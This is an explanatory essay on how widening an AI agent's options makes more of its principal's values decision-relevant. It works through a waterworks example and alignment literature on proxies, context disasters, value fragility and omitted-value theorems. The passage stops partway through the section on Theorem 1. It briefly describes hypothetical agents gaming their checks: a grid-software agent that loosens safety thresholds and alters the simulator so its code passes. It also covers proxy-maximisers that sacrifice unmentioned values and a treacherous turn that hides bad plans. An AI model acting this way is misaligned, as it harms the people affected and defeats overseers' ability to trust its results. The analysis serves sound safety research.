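# Whether a wider range of options makes more of a principal's values matter to an AI agent's decisions

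## What makes a value matter to a decision

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions, often many in a row without anyone checking each one. The person or body it acts for is its principal, a term from economics and law for anyone who leaves a decision to somebody else. A principal cares about many things at once, such as money, time, the state of the local river and whether the neighbours can sleep. Each thing the principal cares about is a value, which decision analysts call an attribute or an objective. To choose well, an agent needs some representation of its principal's values and of the principal's trade-off rates between them, such as how much money the principal would give up for a cleaner river. This representation is the agent's value model.

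An agent doesn't need a complete model of its principal's values for every job. Someone who books a train ticket for a friend needs to know the friend's views on price and arrival time, but not on whaling. People disagree about whether this stays true as agents become more capable. According to one argument, a planner far better than any human would find plans that no human would think of, and some of those plans would do better by sacrificing things that the plans humans make leave untouched. The agent would then need a fuller value model as its capability grew. Critics reply that the agent would need to know only a few preferences if people restricted what it may do, gave it a narrow instruction and had it leave everything else as it was, or built it to defer to its principal on unfamiliar choices. It is also unclear whether people have preferences about options that nobody has yet imagined.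 Judging these claims requires an exact account of when a value matters to a choice, and decision analysts worked out most of that account decades ago.

### The agent's options and its aims

An agent chooses from its option set, which consists of the plans it can both think of and carry out, together with their outcomes. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes much the same thing as the space of policies "tractable for the AI to understand and invent". An option set can therefore widen when the agent becomes more intelligent or gains new material resources. The agent's action space, by contrast, is the set of commands or tools that its designers formally give it. A program permitted only to send e-mail has a tiny action space, but its option set includes whatever it can persuade its correspondents to do.

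Designers rarely write down everything a principal cares about. They use a proxy, a simplified objective that stands in for the full values, and any value the proxy omits is an unmentioned value. Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it has few options, it can only get smiles by doing its assigned work well, and the proxy does no harm. Once it can also administer heroin, whether it should do so depends on an unmentioned value, the health of the people smiling.

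Alignment terminology distinguishes failures in what an agent aims at from failures in what it knows. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do, which researchers now often call intent alignment. This concerns only motive, so Christiano still counts an assistant as aligned if it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, as long as it was trying to do what that person wanted. By the same reasoning, an aligned assistant may cause a bad side effect because it does not know enough about the person's preferences to see that the effect is bad. Value alignment instead means that the agent's own goals match the principal's values. Christiano had once used "the alignment problem" in roughly that sense, for the problem of building systems that share human preferences.

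The difference affects how much an agent has to know. A value-aligned agent would have all of the principal's values, including those that are irrelevant to its present decisions. An intent-aligned agent can start out ignorant of most of them and has to get right only the ones that its options make relevant. Intent alignment is therefore much less demanding if those values stay few, but it loses much of this advantage if a capable agent's options make nearly all of them relevant. Much may then depend on whether the agent is corrigible, meaning that it keeps its principal informed, in control and able to correct it, because the principal can then still repair an incomplete value model.

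### Decision-relevance

Suppose the principal's preferences fit a weighted sum. Each option *x* has a score *x*ᵢ on each value *i*, each value has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the option's utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the principal likes better, is

U(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ.

This is a simplification, because it holds only if the rate at which the principal trades one value for another does not depend on how the rest turn out. But analysts use it widely. Bhattacharjya and Kephart's *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* says the main reason is that it makes people's preferences easy to elicit.

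A value is decision-relevant on an option set if changing its weight from one plausible weight to another can change which option is best, while the weights of the other values stay fixed at some plausible setting. If options tie for best, the change counts only if no option is best under both weights.

Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, describe an earlier version of this idea, the "test of importance" that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa proposed in their textbook on decisions with several objectives. The analyst asks the decision maker whether leaving out a given objective could change the best course of action. Leaving an objective out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so the test compares the principal's actual weight with zero. Comparing any two plausible weights also covers the case where an agent considers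 the objective but gives it the wrong weight. Marttunen and colleagues add that few analysts seem to use the test, presumably because the question is hard to answer in one's head and people get it wrong.

Whether a value is relevant in this sense depends on which weights count as plausible. If the range of weights is wide enough, almost any value on which the options differ will change some choice. If the range is a single point, no value is relevant, even one that decides the choice, because its weight is already known. The range should contain the weights an informed outsider would allow before learning this principal's views, and it should include zero when the worry is that someone has left the value out altogether.

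To illustrate the definition, suppose a town asks an agent to cut the running costs of its waterworks. Each plan has figures for savings and for the change in river quality. The town's utility is savings plus *w* times that change, with *w* somewhere between 0 and 10. At *w* = 10, the town would give up ten units of savings to spare the river one unit of damage.

Plan A saves 10 and plan B saves 14, and neither affects the river. B is therefore better by 4 whatever the value of *w*, so an agent would serve the town equally well in this choice whether or not it knew the town's views on the river.

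Now add plan C, which saves 30 by discharging dirtier water and lowers river quality by 4. Its utility is 30 − 4*w*, which exceeds B's 14 only if *w* is under 4. The weight has become relevant, though the town has not changed its mind about anything. (Checking this takes only the two ends of the range. Utility here is a straight line in *w*, so an option that is best at both 0 and 10 is also best everywhere between. B wins at 10 and C wins at 0, so *w* matters.)

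A yes-or-no test leaves out how much is at stake. A graded test measures the utility the principal loses when the agent acts on the wrong weight. If the agent assumes *w* = 0 and the true weight is 10, it picks C, which is worth 30 − 40 = −10 to the town, instead of B, which is worth 14, so the town loses 24. If the agent assumes 10 and the true weight is 0, it picks B instead of C, and the town loses 16. If the agent assumes 0 and the true weight is 4.5, it picks C, worth 12, instead of B, worth 14. The river is still decision-relevant in this last case, but it hardly matters because the town loses only 2.

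When nobody knows the true weight, the options can be compared by their average loss. If every *w* from 0 to 10 is equally likely, an agent that always picks B loses 3.2 on average compared with one that knows *w*, and an agent that always picks C loses 7.2. So B is the better guess, and finding out the town's weight would improve the agent's result by at most 3.2 on average. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, a technical report in decision analysis, applies this approach more generally. It evaluates the expected utility loss from incorrect weights and uses that to determine how accurately someone has to estimate the weights in a given problem.

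### Important values on which the options do not differ

As A and B illustrate, a value can matter to a choice only if the options differ on it, a rule decision analysts have long relied on. If every option scores the same on a value, that value adds the same amount to every total, however large its weight, so it doesn't affect how the options compare.

People find it hard to accept that something they care about may not matter to a decision. Marttunen and colleagues re-examined a real decision about wastewater systems near Zürich, where three treatment plants were close to capacity and ten stakeholders had weighed thirteen alternatives. On the objective of keeping biocides out of the groundwater, every alternative scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Presumably everyone involved cared about this objective, but no weight on it could have changed the decision. Marttunen and colleagues therefore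 separate an objective's general importance from its impact range, the difference between the worst and best alternatives' scores on it, and treat objectives with high importance and a low range as candidates for removal.

The same point governs how analysts set weights. They often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 100, and on such a scale a weight means nothing apart from the range. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the example of a tenant for whom a rent cut from $300 to $280 is worth as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. Say the rent cut covers 10 points of the rent scale and the shorter journey covers 50 points of the distance scale. Then rent needs five times the weight of distance to make the two equal. If 15 and 5 miles are instead the worst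 and best distances on offer, the same journey covers all 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight. The tenant's tastes are the same in both cases. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the general correction: when the range of one attribute changes by a factor *T* and the weights sum to one, its weight should go from *w* to

*Tw* / (*Tw* + 1 − *w*).

At *T* = 0, where the options no longer differ, the weight is zero. (In the waterworks example *w* is a trade-off rate in fixed units, so it stays put when options come and go. The range shows up in the river scores.)

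*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows that analysts can go badly wrong if they don't adjust weights to the range of the options. In its example, a car buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. If an analyst stretches that $200 range over a full scale from 0 to 10 and keeps the weight of 0.7, the cheapest car wins with a score of 7.0, although it is the worst, or tied for worst, on everything else. If the weights are instead proportional to the ranges, the weight on price falls to about 0.18 and the most expensive car wins easily.

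Experiments suggest that when an attribute's range changes, most people adjust its weight too little or not at all. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt told students to take ranges into account, then changed the range of one attribute and asked for new weights. The students did not adjust them properly. In a second experiment, they doubled the range of one attribute in a simple choice between cars and asked whether the weights should change, and most subjects thought they should not. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found smaller adjustments than theory requires. Monat reports their average adjustment as 0.34 on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment).

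Whether people's weights respond to the range depends on how they are asked. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared several methods and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Monat reports a value of 0.12 for these ratings on the same index, against 0.63 to 0.78 when Fischer had people state trade-offs. A principal who answers the question "how much do you care about the river?" is probably reporting a general attitude, but an agent needs to know how much of one thing the principal would give up for another. Monat takes the stability of people's answers as a reason to let them keep their weights and to measure every attribute on a fixed scale, from the worst to the best that the decision maker has experienced or can imagine. That works for buying cars, but it is less clear what such a scale would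 mean for a plan outside anything the principal has experienced or imagined.

### Values on which the options differ without changing the choice

Options must differ on a value for it to matter to a decision, but that difference is far from sufficient. In the Swiss case, the alternatives differed on nearly everything. Marttunen and colleagues started from equal weights and reset the weight of each objective in turn to 0 and then to 0.25. An earlier study of 61 sets of objectives supported this range, since the highest weight people gave any objective was mostly between 0.1 and 0.25. For twelve of the eighteen objectives tested in the Swiss case, the ranking of the leading alternatives did not change.

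Marttunen and colleagues then deleted six objectives and recomputed the results for all ten stakeholders. The top choice changed for one of them, whose first and second options swapped places. This is decent evidence that a value model can leave out a third of what people said they cared about and still usually produce the right choice. But the six were picked because they seemed unimportant or seemed to have little effect on the rankings, and a less careful selection could have changed the results more. For example, an expert had rated avoiding future cost increases as low in relevance, yet it was among the three objectives to which the rankings were most sensitive.

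Whether a value matters to a decision depends on how the options' scores on it correlate with their scores on other values. If the plans that save the most money are also best for the river, how the principal weights money against the river makes little difference. The weighting matters when plans that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Plan C made the river relevant in this way, because it saved more money but left the river dirtier. Marttunen and colleagues call these conflicts critical trade-offs and look for them by searching for strong negative correlations. In the Swiss data, pairs of objectives with a fairly strong positive correlation outnumbered the negative pairs by 59 to 20, which partly explains why the results were so stable.

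### An option that makes a value irrelevant again

Suppose the agent now finds plan D, which saves 32 and leaves the river alone. D beats C on both counts and beats A and B on savings, so it is best at every *w*, and the weight no longer affects the decision. An option dominates another when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The agent can discard a dominated option without knowing any weights.

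John Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa devised a procedure called even swaps for choosing without first writing down all of one's preferences. Dominance is one of its tools. Bhattacharjya and Kephart illustrate it with a manager, Zoe, who is hiring one of four people. Chris scores at least as well as Diane on every attribute, so Zoe rules out Diane. Alice beats Bob on everything except communication skills, where she is one point behind. Zoe judges that Alice's other advantages more than make up for this, so she rules out Bob too. Alice and Chris have equal communication scores, so Zoe can ignore that attribute. The remaining trade-off is that Alice has better references and six years of experience to Chris's two, but is one point behind on technical skills. Zoe decides that this point is worth one year of experience, which makes Alice equivalent to a candidate with five years of experience and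 one more point. That candidate dominates Chris, so Zoe hires Alice.

Zoe stated only one trade-off rate, and it did not have to be accurate. Alice would still have ranked higher if Zoe had said the point was worth three years.

Dominating options are unlikely to turn up often, though. Bhattacharjya and Kephart point out that among randomly drawn options, the chance that one dominates another falls exponentially with the number of attributes. If scores are independent, the chance that a given option beats another on every attribute is one in four for two attributes and about one in a thousand for ten. For a principal with hundreds of values, one option would almost never dominate another by chance.

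A value can become irrelevant even when one plan does not dominate another. A plan that saved 31 and harmed the river by a tenth of a unit would not dominate B, since the river comes out slightly worse, but it would beat B at any weight on the river below 170, and the town's is at most 10. Bhattacharjya and Kephart use a probabilistic version, in which the system counts one option as better if it is likely enough to be better, given the probabilities it assigns to possible weights. In their simulations, the chance of finding such a pair hardly depended on the number of attributes. Because the test is probabilistic, the system will sometimes be wrong about which option the person prefers, so it asks the person to compare the two before it discards anything.

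D makes the river irrelevant only if the description of D is complete. If D also fills the valley with a smell that nobody thought to score, it does not dominate any other option, and the agent's confidence that no weights are needed is based on an incomplete comparison.

The agent may keep looking for plans even after it correctly chooses D. Suppose it finds plan E, which saves 50, lowers river quality by 4 and makes the neighbourhood noisier, a change of −3 on a value with its own weight *v*, which can also be anything from 0 to 10. E is worth 50 − 4*w* − 3*v* and beats D only if 4*w* + 3*v* is under 18, so the choice now depends on both weights. An agent that ignored both would choose E, and if the town's weight on each were 10, E would be worth 52 less to the town than D.

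| Plan added | Savings | River | Noise | Utility | Best plan so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | A |
| B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | B at every *w* |
| C | 30 | −4 | 0 | 30 − 4*w* | C if *w* < 4, otherwise B |
| D | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 | D at every *w* |
| E | 50 | −4 | −3 | 50 − 4*w* − 3*v* | E if 4*w* + 3*v* < 18, otherwise D |

Whether *w* matters also depends on *v*. If *v*, the weight the town puts on noise, is above 6, D is the best option however much the town cares about the river. So an agent that learned *v* = 8 could choose D without learning *w*, although *w* was relevant when it started.

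### Choosing the best option and ranking them all

As the plans accumulated, the number of weights that affected the best choice went from none to one, back to none, and then to two. A wider set of options doesn't always make more values relevant to the choice, because an extra option can make existing trade-offs irrelevant.

After D arrives, the agent no longer needs *w* to choose the best option, but it still needs *w* to rank B against C. Adding an option creates new pairs and removes none of the old ones, so the value model needed to rank every pair can grow but never shrink. If the agent only has to choose one option, the model it needs can shrink. The full ranking is still useful in practice because options can disappear. If D's supplier goes bankrupt before E becomes available, the town is back to choosing between B and C, and the river matters to that decision.

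A choice among *n* options also requires at most *n* − 1 utility differences, however many values the principal has. The agent can pick the best option once it knows how much better or worse each of the others is than any one reference option. For the five plans, that takes four numbers. Compared with D, plan A is worth 22 less, B is worth 18 less, C is worth 2 + 4*w* less, and E is worth 18 − 4*w* − 3*v* more. If C harmed a thousand other things besides the river, its difference from D would still be one number.

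This helps most when someone can supply the number directly. A town council that reads descriptions of D and E can often tell which it prefers without listing or weighting its reasons. An agent working alone has to estimate the difference, and for a plan that affects a thousand values it needs either a thousand weights or a reliable shortcut. Also, *n* − 1 is small only when *n* is small. A planner that compares millions of plans cannot ask the council about each one, so it has to discard nearly all of them using whatever value model it already has.

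## How greater capability brings new values into decisions

The waterworks agent had five plans to compare. A superhuman planner would have far more, and it would have to keep adding values to its model if the best plans kept requiring sacrifices of things that no earlier plan had affected.

### An objective that works on few options and fails on many

Arbital uses the term "context disaster" for cases where an AI does good while it is weak and harm once it is more capable. It calls one cause "more possibilities, more problems". The AI's objective need not change. People like the plan that scores highest on that objective when the AI has few plans to choose from, but once it has more, a plan they don't like scores highest.

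In Arbital's notation, *V* stands for people's true values and *U* for the AI's objective. The zero point of *V* is the outcome of never running the AI, so a negative *V* means that people would have been better off without it. Π₁ is the narrow set of plans and Π₂ the wider one. The problem occurs when

E[*V* | the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected *U*] > 0, but

E[*V* | the plan in Π₂ with the highest expected *U*] < 0.

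E is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the AI thinks each one is. The AI is therefore not making a factual mistake on the second line. It expects an outcome that people would rate below zero, and it chooses the plan anyway because *U* leaves out whatever makes the outcome bad. (Arbital separates this from a "treacherous turn", in which the AI knows from the start that its plan will end badly for people and hides this from them.)

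For the waterworks plans, let *U* be savings alone, and let the town's true weights on the river and on noise both be 10. Offered A and B, the agent picks B, which is worth 14 to the town. When C is added, it picks C, worth −10. With D added, it picks a plan worth 32, and with E added, it picks one worth −20. Widening the set turned a good result into a bad one twice and a bad one into a good one once. This meets Arbital's condition, which requires only that some widening does harm.

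Arbital's smile example has several stages. It doesn't list the values at stake in each, but they are easy to supply:

| What the AI can do | How it gets the most smiles | What it would have to take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Only its assigned tasks | It does them well | Nothing further |
| Control simple robots | It tickles people | Their wish to be left alone |
| Model people in detail | It gives them heroin | Their health and independence |
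| Rebuild matter at the molecular scale | It fills the galaxies it can reach with tiny smiley faces | Whether any people are left |

After the tickling incident, the programmers change the objective so that smiles from tickling no longer count. This fixes the problem until the AI learns about heroin, which gives it another way to make people smile.

The harmless first row is plausible for real systems. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) considers an AI told to make paperclips, filter spam or cure someone's cancer. If the AI isn't very powerful, it will probably improve a factory, sort the mail or look for compounds that attack cancer cells, as its owners intended.

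### Where the new options come from

Some options are available all along, but nobody thinks of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives an example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A wheelchair user whose mother is inside a burning building has an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a specified outcome more probable. The device doesn't understand English, so its owner specifies that the mother should be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

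A human rescuer might also have been able to blow up the gas main, but nobody would think of it. The plans a rescuer would think of, such as fetching a ladder or a fire crew, both get the mother away from the fire and keep her alive, so nobody has to decide how much distance her survival is worth. A deeper search makes that trade-off relevant because it finds plans that get her away from the fire but kill her.

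According to Yudkowsky, people's instructions sound safer to them than they are because people don't consider plans they would rate as terrible. He compares this with a mistake by some biologists, who thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. They claimed that when natural selection favours groups with small populations, individuals will restrain their breeding. When experimenters enforced this kind of selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females.

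Other options require physical power over things that people could not previously change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) a machine that reverses the acidification of the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process. Few things matter more to people than breathable air, but almost no human plan has had to consider the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere, because people's actions barely change it. Burning fossil fuels uses up oxygen, but howardlee (2016), in *Ocean Oxygen*, a post on the climate website Skeptical Science, puts the decline at about 4 parts per million a year, out of 210,000. At that rate it would take over 500 years to lose one percent of the oxygen. Someone choosing between two power stations can therefore ignore the effect, but a machine that can alter the chemistry of whole oceans has to consider what its actions would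 do to the oxygen supply.

Capability also helps an agent get around a prohibition. If the owner of the Outcome Pump forbids it to scatter the building's materials, the mother falls out of a second-floor window and breaks her neck. Suppose the town bans discharges into the river, which rules out C and E. A weak planner goes back to D, which saves 32 and does no harm. A stronger one might find a plan F that saves 45 by burying waste above the town's groundwater. While E was available, an agent that counted only savings would never have chosen F, so nobody would have noticed that its objective left out groundwater.

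*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with a hypothetical coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so the code still passes. Designers can usually rule out a particular failure once they have identified it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

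Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can predict which values will be needed to judge the path a powerful genie takes. Russell (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about machines in *If We Succeed*. He thinks it makes sense to give a machine a fixed objective only if people can completely and correctly specify whatever they care about within the machine's "scope of action". People can do this for a program that plays Go on a simulated board, but Russell thinks there is very little chance of doing it for a highly capable machine acting in the real world.

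Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the designer having to settle the objective beforehand. If nobody can tell which values a plan will affect, a designer who gets only one attempt has to include them all. But the plan the agent eventually finds may affect only a few of them.

### Losing a single value

*Value is Fragile* (2009), another essay by Yudkowsky, considers a powerful agent that has nearly all human values but lacks one. An agent without the human dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If it valued the feelings people enjoy but not whether those feelings correspond to anything real, it might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing so. If it valued everything except conscious experience, it might fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this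 last case is possible.

*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The complexity of value is the claim that a few simple rules can't summarise what people care about. The fragility of value is the claim that losing even a small part of the rules that make up people's values could lead to results that most people would find unacceptable. The entry compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend.

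Whether value is fragile in this sense depends on the agent's options as much as on the values. An agent choosing among plans A to E for the waterworks could choose just as well without any view on boredom, since none of the plans makes the town's life more repetitive. The dislike of repetition becomes decisive only for an agent that can determine what everyone experiences from then on. Yudkowsky's cases are thought experiments about agents with that much power, and he refers readers to a long series of other essays for most of the argument. The cases make it plausible that several values would each be decisive for an agent with almost unlimited power, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that is only somewhat better than people at running a waterworks.

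A machine clever enough to carry out the plans in these stories may know that people object to suffocating and still choose a plan that suffocates them, if its objective gives the objection no weight. Yudkowsky's claim is about how much has to go into what a superintelligence wants. In a note added to his essay on wishes in May 2024, he says he never meant that it would be unable to predict or understand human values.

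Even if an agent needs a larger value model as it becomes more capable, the note also weakens the argument that its designers must supply all of it. The agent may also get better at learning what people value, and an intent-aligned agent would use what it learned.

### Carbon dioxide as a precedent

New technology has made a long-standing value relevant to human decisions too. People in 1700 may have cared about sea life as much as people do now, but they could hardly change the chemistry of the oceans, so they didn't have to decide how much acidity to accept in return for heat and transport. People have to make that decision now that they burn coal and oil on a large scale. MBARI, a marine research institute in California, reports that the oceans absorb about a third of the carbon dioxide that people produce by burning fossil fuels. This is gradually making seawater more acidic, and marine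 animals will need more oxygen to survive as more of the gas dissolves.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that neither the engineers who developed new technologies nor the societies that supported them wanted pollution and climate change. The plans people chose between differed in their effects on the oceans well before most of those people knew it. A value can therefore be decision-relevant without the decision maker realising it, and an agent that reported only the trade-offs it had noticed could miss such effects.

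Burning fossil fuels also lowers the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere, but the effect has remained too small to influence anyone's choice of fuel. A great increase in physical power made only one of these two values relevant.

### A worse objective does not always need more information

These examples show a fixed objective producing worse results as the options widen, but they don't show that the agent needs information about more values. Suppose the town cares only about savings and the river, and gives the river 10 times the weight of savings. The agent counts only savings. It finds a plan that saves 30 and lowers river quality by 4, then one that saves 300 and lowers it by 40, then one that saves 3,000 and lowers it by 400. Each time it takes the newest plan, and the town ends up 10, then 100, then 1,000 worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The results get worse without limit,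 but the agent is only ever missing one number, the weight on the river.

Higher stakes do require the agent to know this weight more precisely. The town's loss from an error in the weight is at most the error times the difference in river damage between the plans. If the possible damage grows a thousandfold, the agent must know the weight a thousand times more precisely to keep the loss under the same limit. That takes about ten more binary digits, far less information than the agent would need to learn about a thousand new values.

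More options can also make an objective less reliable even if it includes all of the principal's values. If *U* is an imperfect estimate of the true value *V*, the plan with the highest *U* tends to be one that *U* overrates, an effect Arbital calls Goodhart's Curse. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the errors in *U* are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, *U* overrates the best-looking of ten plans by about 1.5, of a thousand by 3.2 and of a million by 4.9. An agent can reduce this error by estimating more accurately or by discounting high scores, but not by adding more values to the objective.

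Rejecting a worse plan doesn't take more information either. The plan in the last row of the smile table is the most disastrous and the easiest to rule out, because the agent only has to know that people want to go on living. It needs much more detailed knowledge of what people like to judge whether some tickling is acceptable.

The need for information keeps growing only if, each time the designers add the value that rules out the agent's current favourite plan, the new favourite gives up some other value that the objective still leaves out. The argument therefore assumes that the best plans a more capable agent finds will tend to give up unmentioned values, and different ones as its options widen. Its examples illustrate this premise but don't establish it.

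### Whether the best new plans give up unmentioned values

One reason to think greater capability brings new values into decisions is that different goals draw on the same resources. Land, energy, money and people's time can serve the agent's objective or something else the principal cares about. A weak agent uses little of these, so everything else can continue much as before. A more capable agent can take far more of them away from other uses, and if its objective always rewards using a little more, it has no reason to stop before it takes what the principal needs.

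Another reason is that an agent can sacrifice whatever its objective ignores without lowering its score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box. If the objective mentions only the box, it may implicitly express indifference to a vase in the robot's path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that such an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on its task. For example, if the river has a weight of zero, a plan that saves 32.01 and ruins the river beats plan D, which saves 32 and does no harm. The agent can therefore do great damage without a strong conflict between savings and the river, as long as the most profitable plan, by however small a margin, is a harmful one.

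Arbital adds that the highest score on a simple objective often lies at an extreme, a problem it calls edge instantiation. If the objective is to produce smiles, smiles from real happiness may still count, but tiny molecular smiley faces take fewer resources to produce. Designers who remove the extremes they can see in a narrow set of plans will tend to miss others that become available in a wider set.

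The main reason to doubt the premise is that a more capable agent also finds options that avoid trade-offs, such as plan D. A better search for cancer drugs may turn up a compound that attacks the tumour and spares healthy cells, so the patient no longer has to choose between a longer life and a bearable one. If a cheaper source of power also emits less carbon and is no worse in any other respect, nobody has to decide how much ocean acidity to accept for electricity. Such dominating options are less likely to arise by chance as the number of values grows, but a capable planner can search for them deliberately.

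But the agent can do this only if it knows what to avoid harming. An agent that counts only savings would need luck to choose D over a slightly more profitable plan that ruins the river. An agent that knows the town cares about the river and about noise can look for plans that avoid both kinds of harm, even if it has no idea how the town would trade one off against the other. Greater capability can therefore reduce an agent's need for precise trade-off rates while making it more valuable to have a complete list of what matters.

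Ordinary decisions provide little evidence about which tendency is stronger. In the Zürich wastewater case, the top choices barely changed when analysts dropped some of the objectives, but nobody had searched millions of plans for the one that scored highest on the remaining objectives. Such a search is much more likely to find a plan that does badly on the dropped objectives.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

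Marklund and colleagues come closest to proving that the need for information grows with capability. In their model, an agent knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a proxy for the designer's true reward, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. They compare its results with two baselines. The first is a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot run by an untrained neural network, which would probably just fall over. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to what anyone wants, which is likely to leave the world in a state nobody would want. They study settings where the second does far worse than the first, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

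Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits about the true reward that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold. In simplified notation,

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*s*, *q*).

Here *s* is the safety threshold, *q* is roughly the value from maximising an unrelated objective, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. For each outcome, a capable agent that tried to bring it about would have some average chance of success across the environments it might face, and *p* is the highest of these averages.

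Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and the agent has to reach a safe one at least half the time. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy has to contain at least 2.3 million bits. It has to contain so many because the designer settles it before anyone knows which outcomes the environment will allow, so it has to identify safe outcomes for about a million different situations. If the designer knew which outcomes were attainable first, the minimum would drop to 2.3 bits.

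Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be prohibitively large. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But *D* depends on how hard it is to find *some* safe outcome, which can take very few bits even if describing each one takes terabytes. The terabyte figure is realistic only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

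Another of their theorems covers agents with limited capability. If an agent has to keep its behaviour close enough to the uninformed policy, some proxy will do better than that policy even with an arbitrarily small, but nonzero, amount of information about values. Together, the results imply that a sufficiently constrained agent can stay above the safety threshold with almost no information about values, whereas a very capable one may need a great deal. However, the theorem for constrained agents guarantees only that the improvement is greater than zero, so it might be tiny.

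The main theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. Every outcome in a group has the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. They argue that the minimum might hardly fall, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations.

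Human values don't seem to be independent even between groups. People who object to pollution in their river will probably object to it in their lake. If the weighted sum holds, a thousand weights of 20 bits each take up 20,000 bits and determine the utility of every outcome that differs only on those thousand values, including outcomes nobody has imagined. The number of plans can then grow without limit while the value model stays the same size. The theorem's large numbers apply if new plans lead to outcomes that nobody could rate from the values already in the model. Anyone who knows that people need to breathe can rate the plan of Russell's suffocating machine, so it is not such a case.

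## What it costs the principal when values are left out

Leaving the river out of the waterworks agent's objective did the town no harm until the agent found plan C. In general, the harm from such omissions depends on what an agent does with the things its objective ignores. Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model the problem mathematically and work out when the principal ends up worse off, and by how much.

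### Many values and one budget

The principal in the model cares about *L* values. A state of the world is a list of levels *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₗ), one for each value, and the principal's utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever any level rises. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises whenever any level rises. Lowering one level therefore frees resources for the others. Each value *i* also has a lowest possible level, *b*ᵢ.

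The principal cannot change the world directly and can tell the agent about only *J* of the *L* values (*J* < *L*). The agent's proxy rises with each of those *J* values and does not depend on the others. Starting from the present state, the agent moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's route, so their results don't depend on the method of optimisation.

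"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the levels of these four values. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers give the agent a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality. The site begins with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. As the agent optimises the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four values the designers choose.

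Suppose, for example, that no level can go below zero and that the site starts with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement, and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. The agent might first bring all four to 5, for a total of 20, the highest the budget allows. This raises the proxy, which adds up only revenue and engagement, from 6 to 10. The agent can then raise the proxy to 14.1 by increasing revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and letting diversity and well-being fall to zero, but the total also falls to 14.1. The proxy improved at every step, but the total ended lower than it started, so the designers would have done better to leave the ranking alone.

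### Why the omitted values fall to their minimum

Diversity and well-being hit zero in this example because of a general result, Theorem 1. If the agent's changes settle on a final state *s*\*, then for every unmentioned value *k*,

*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ.

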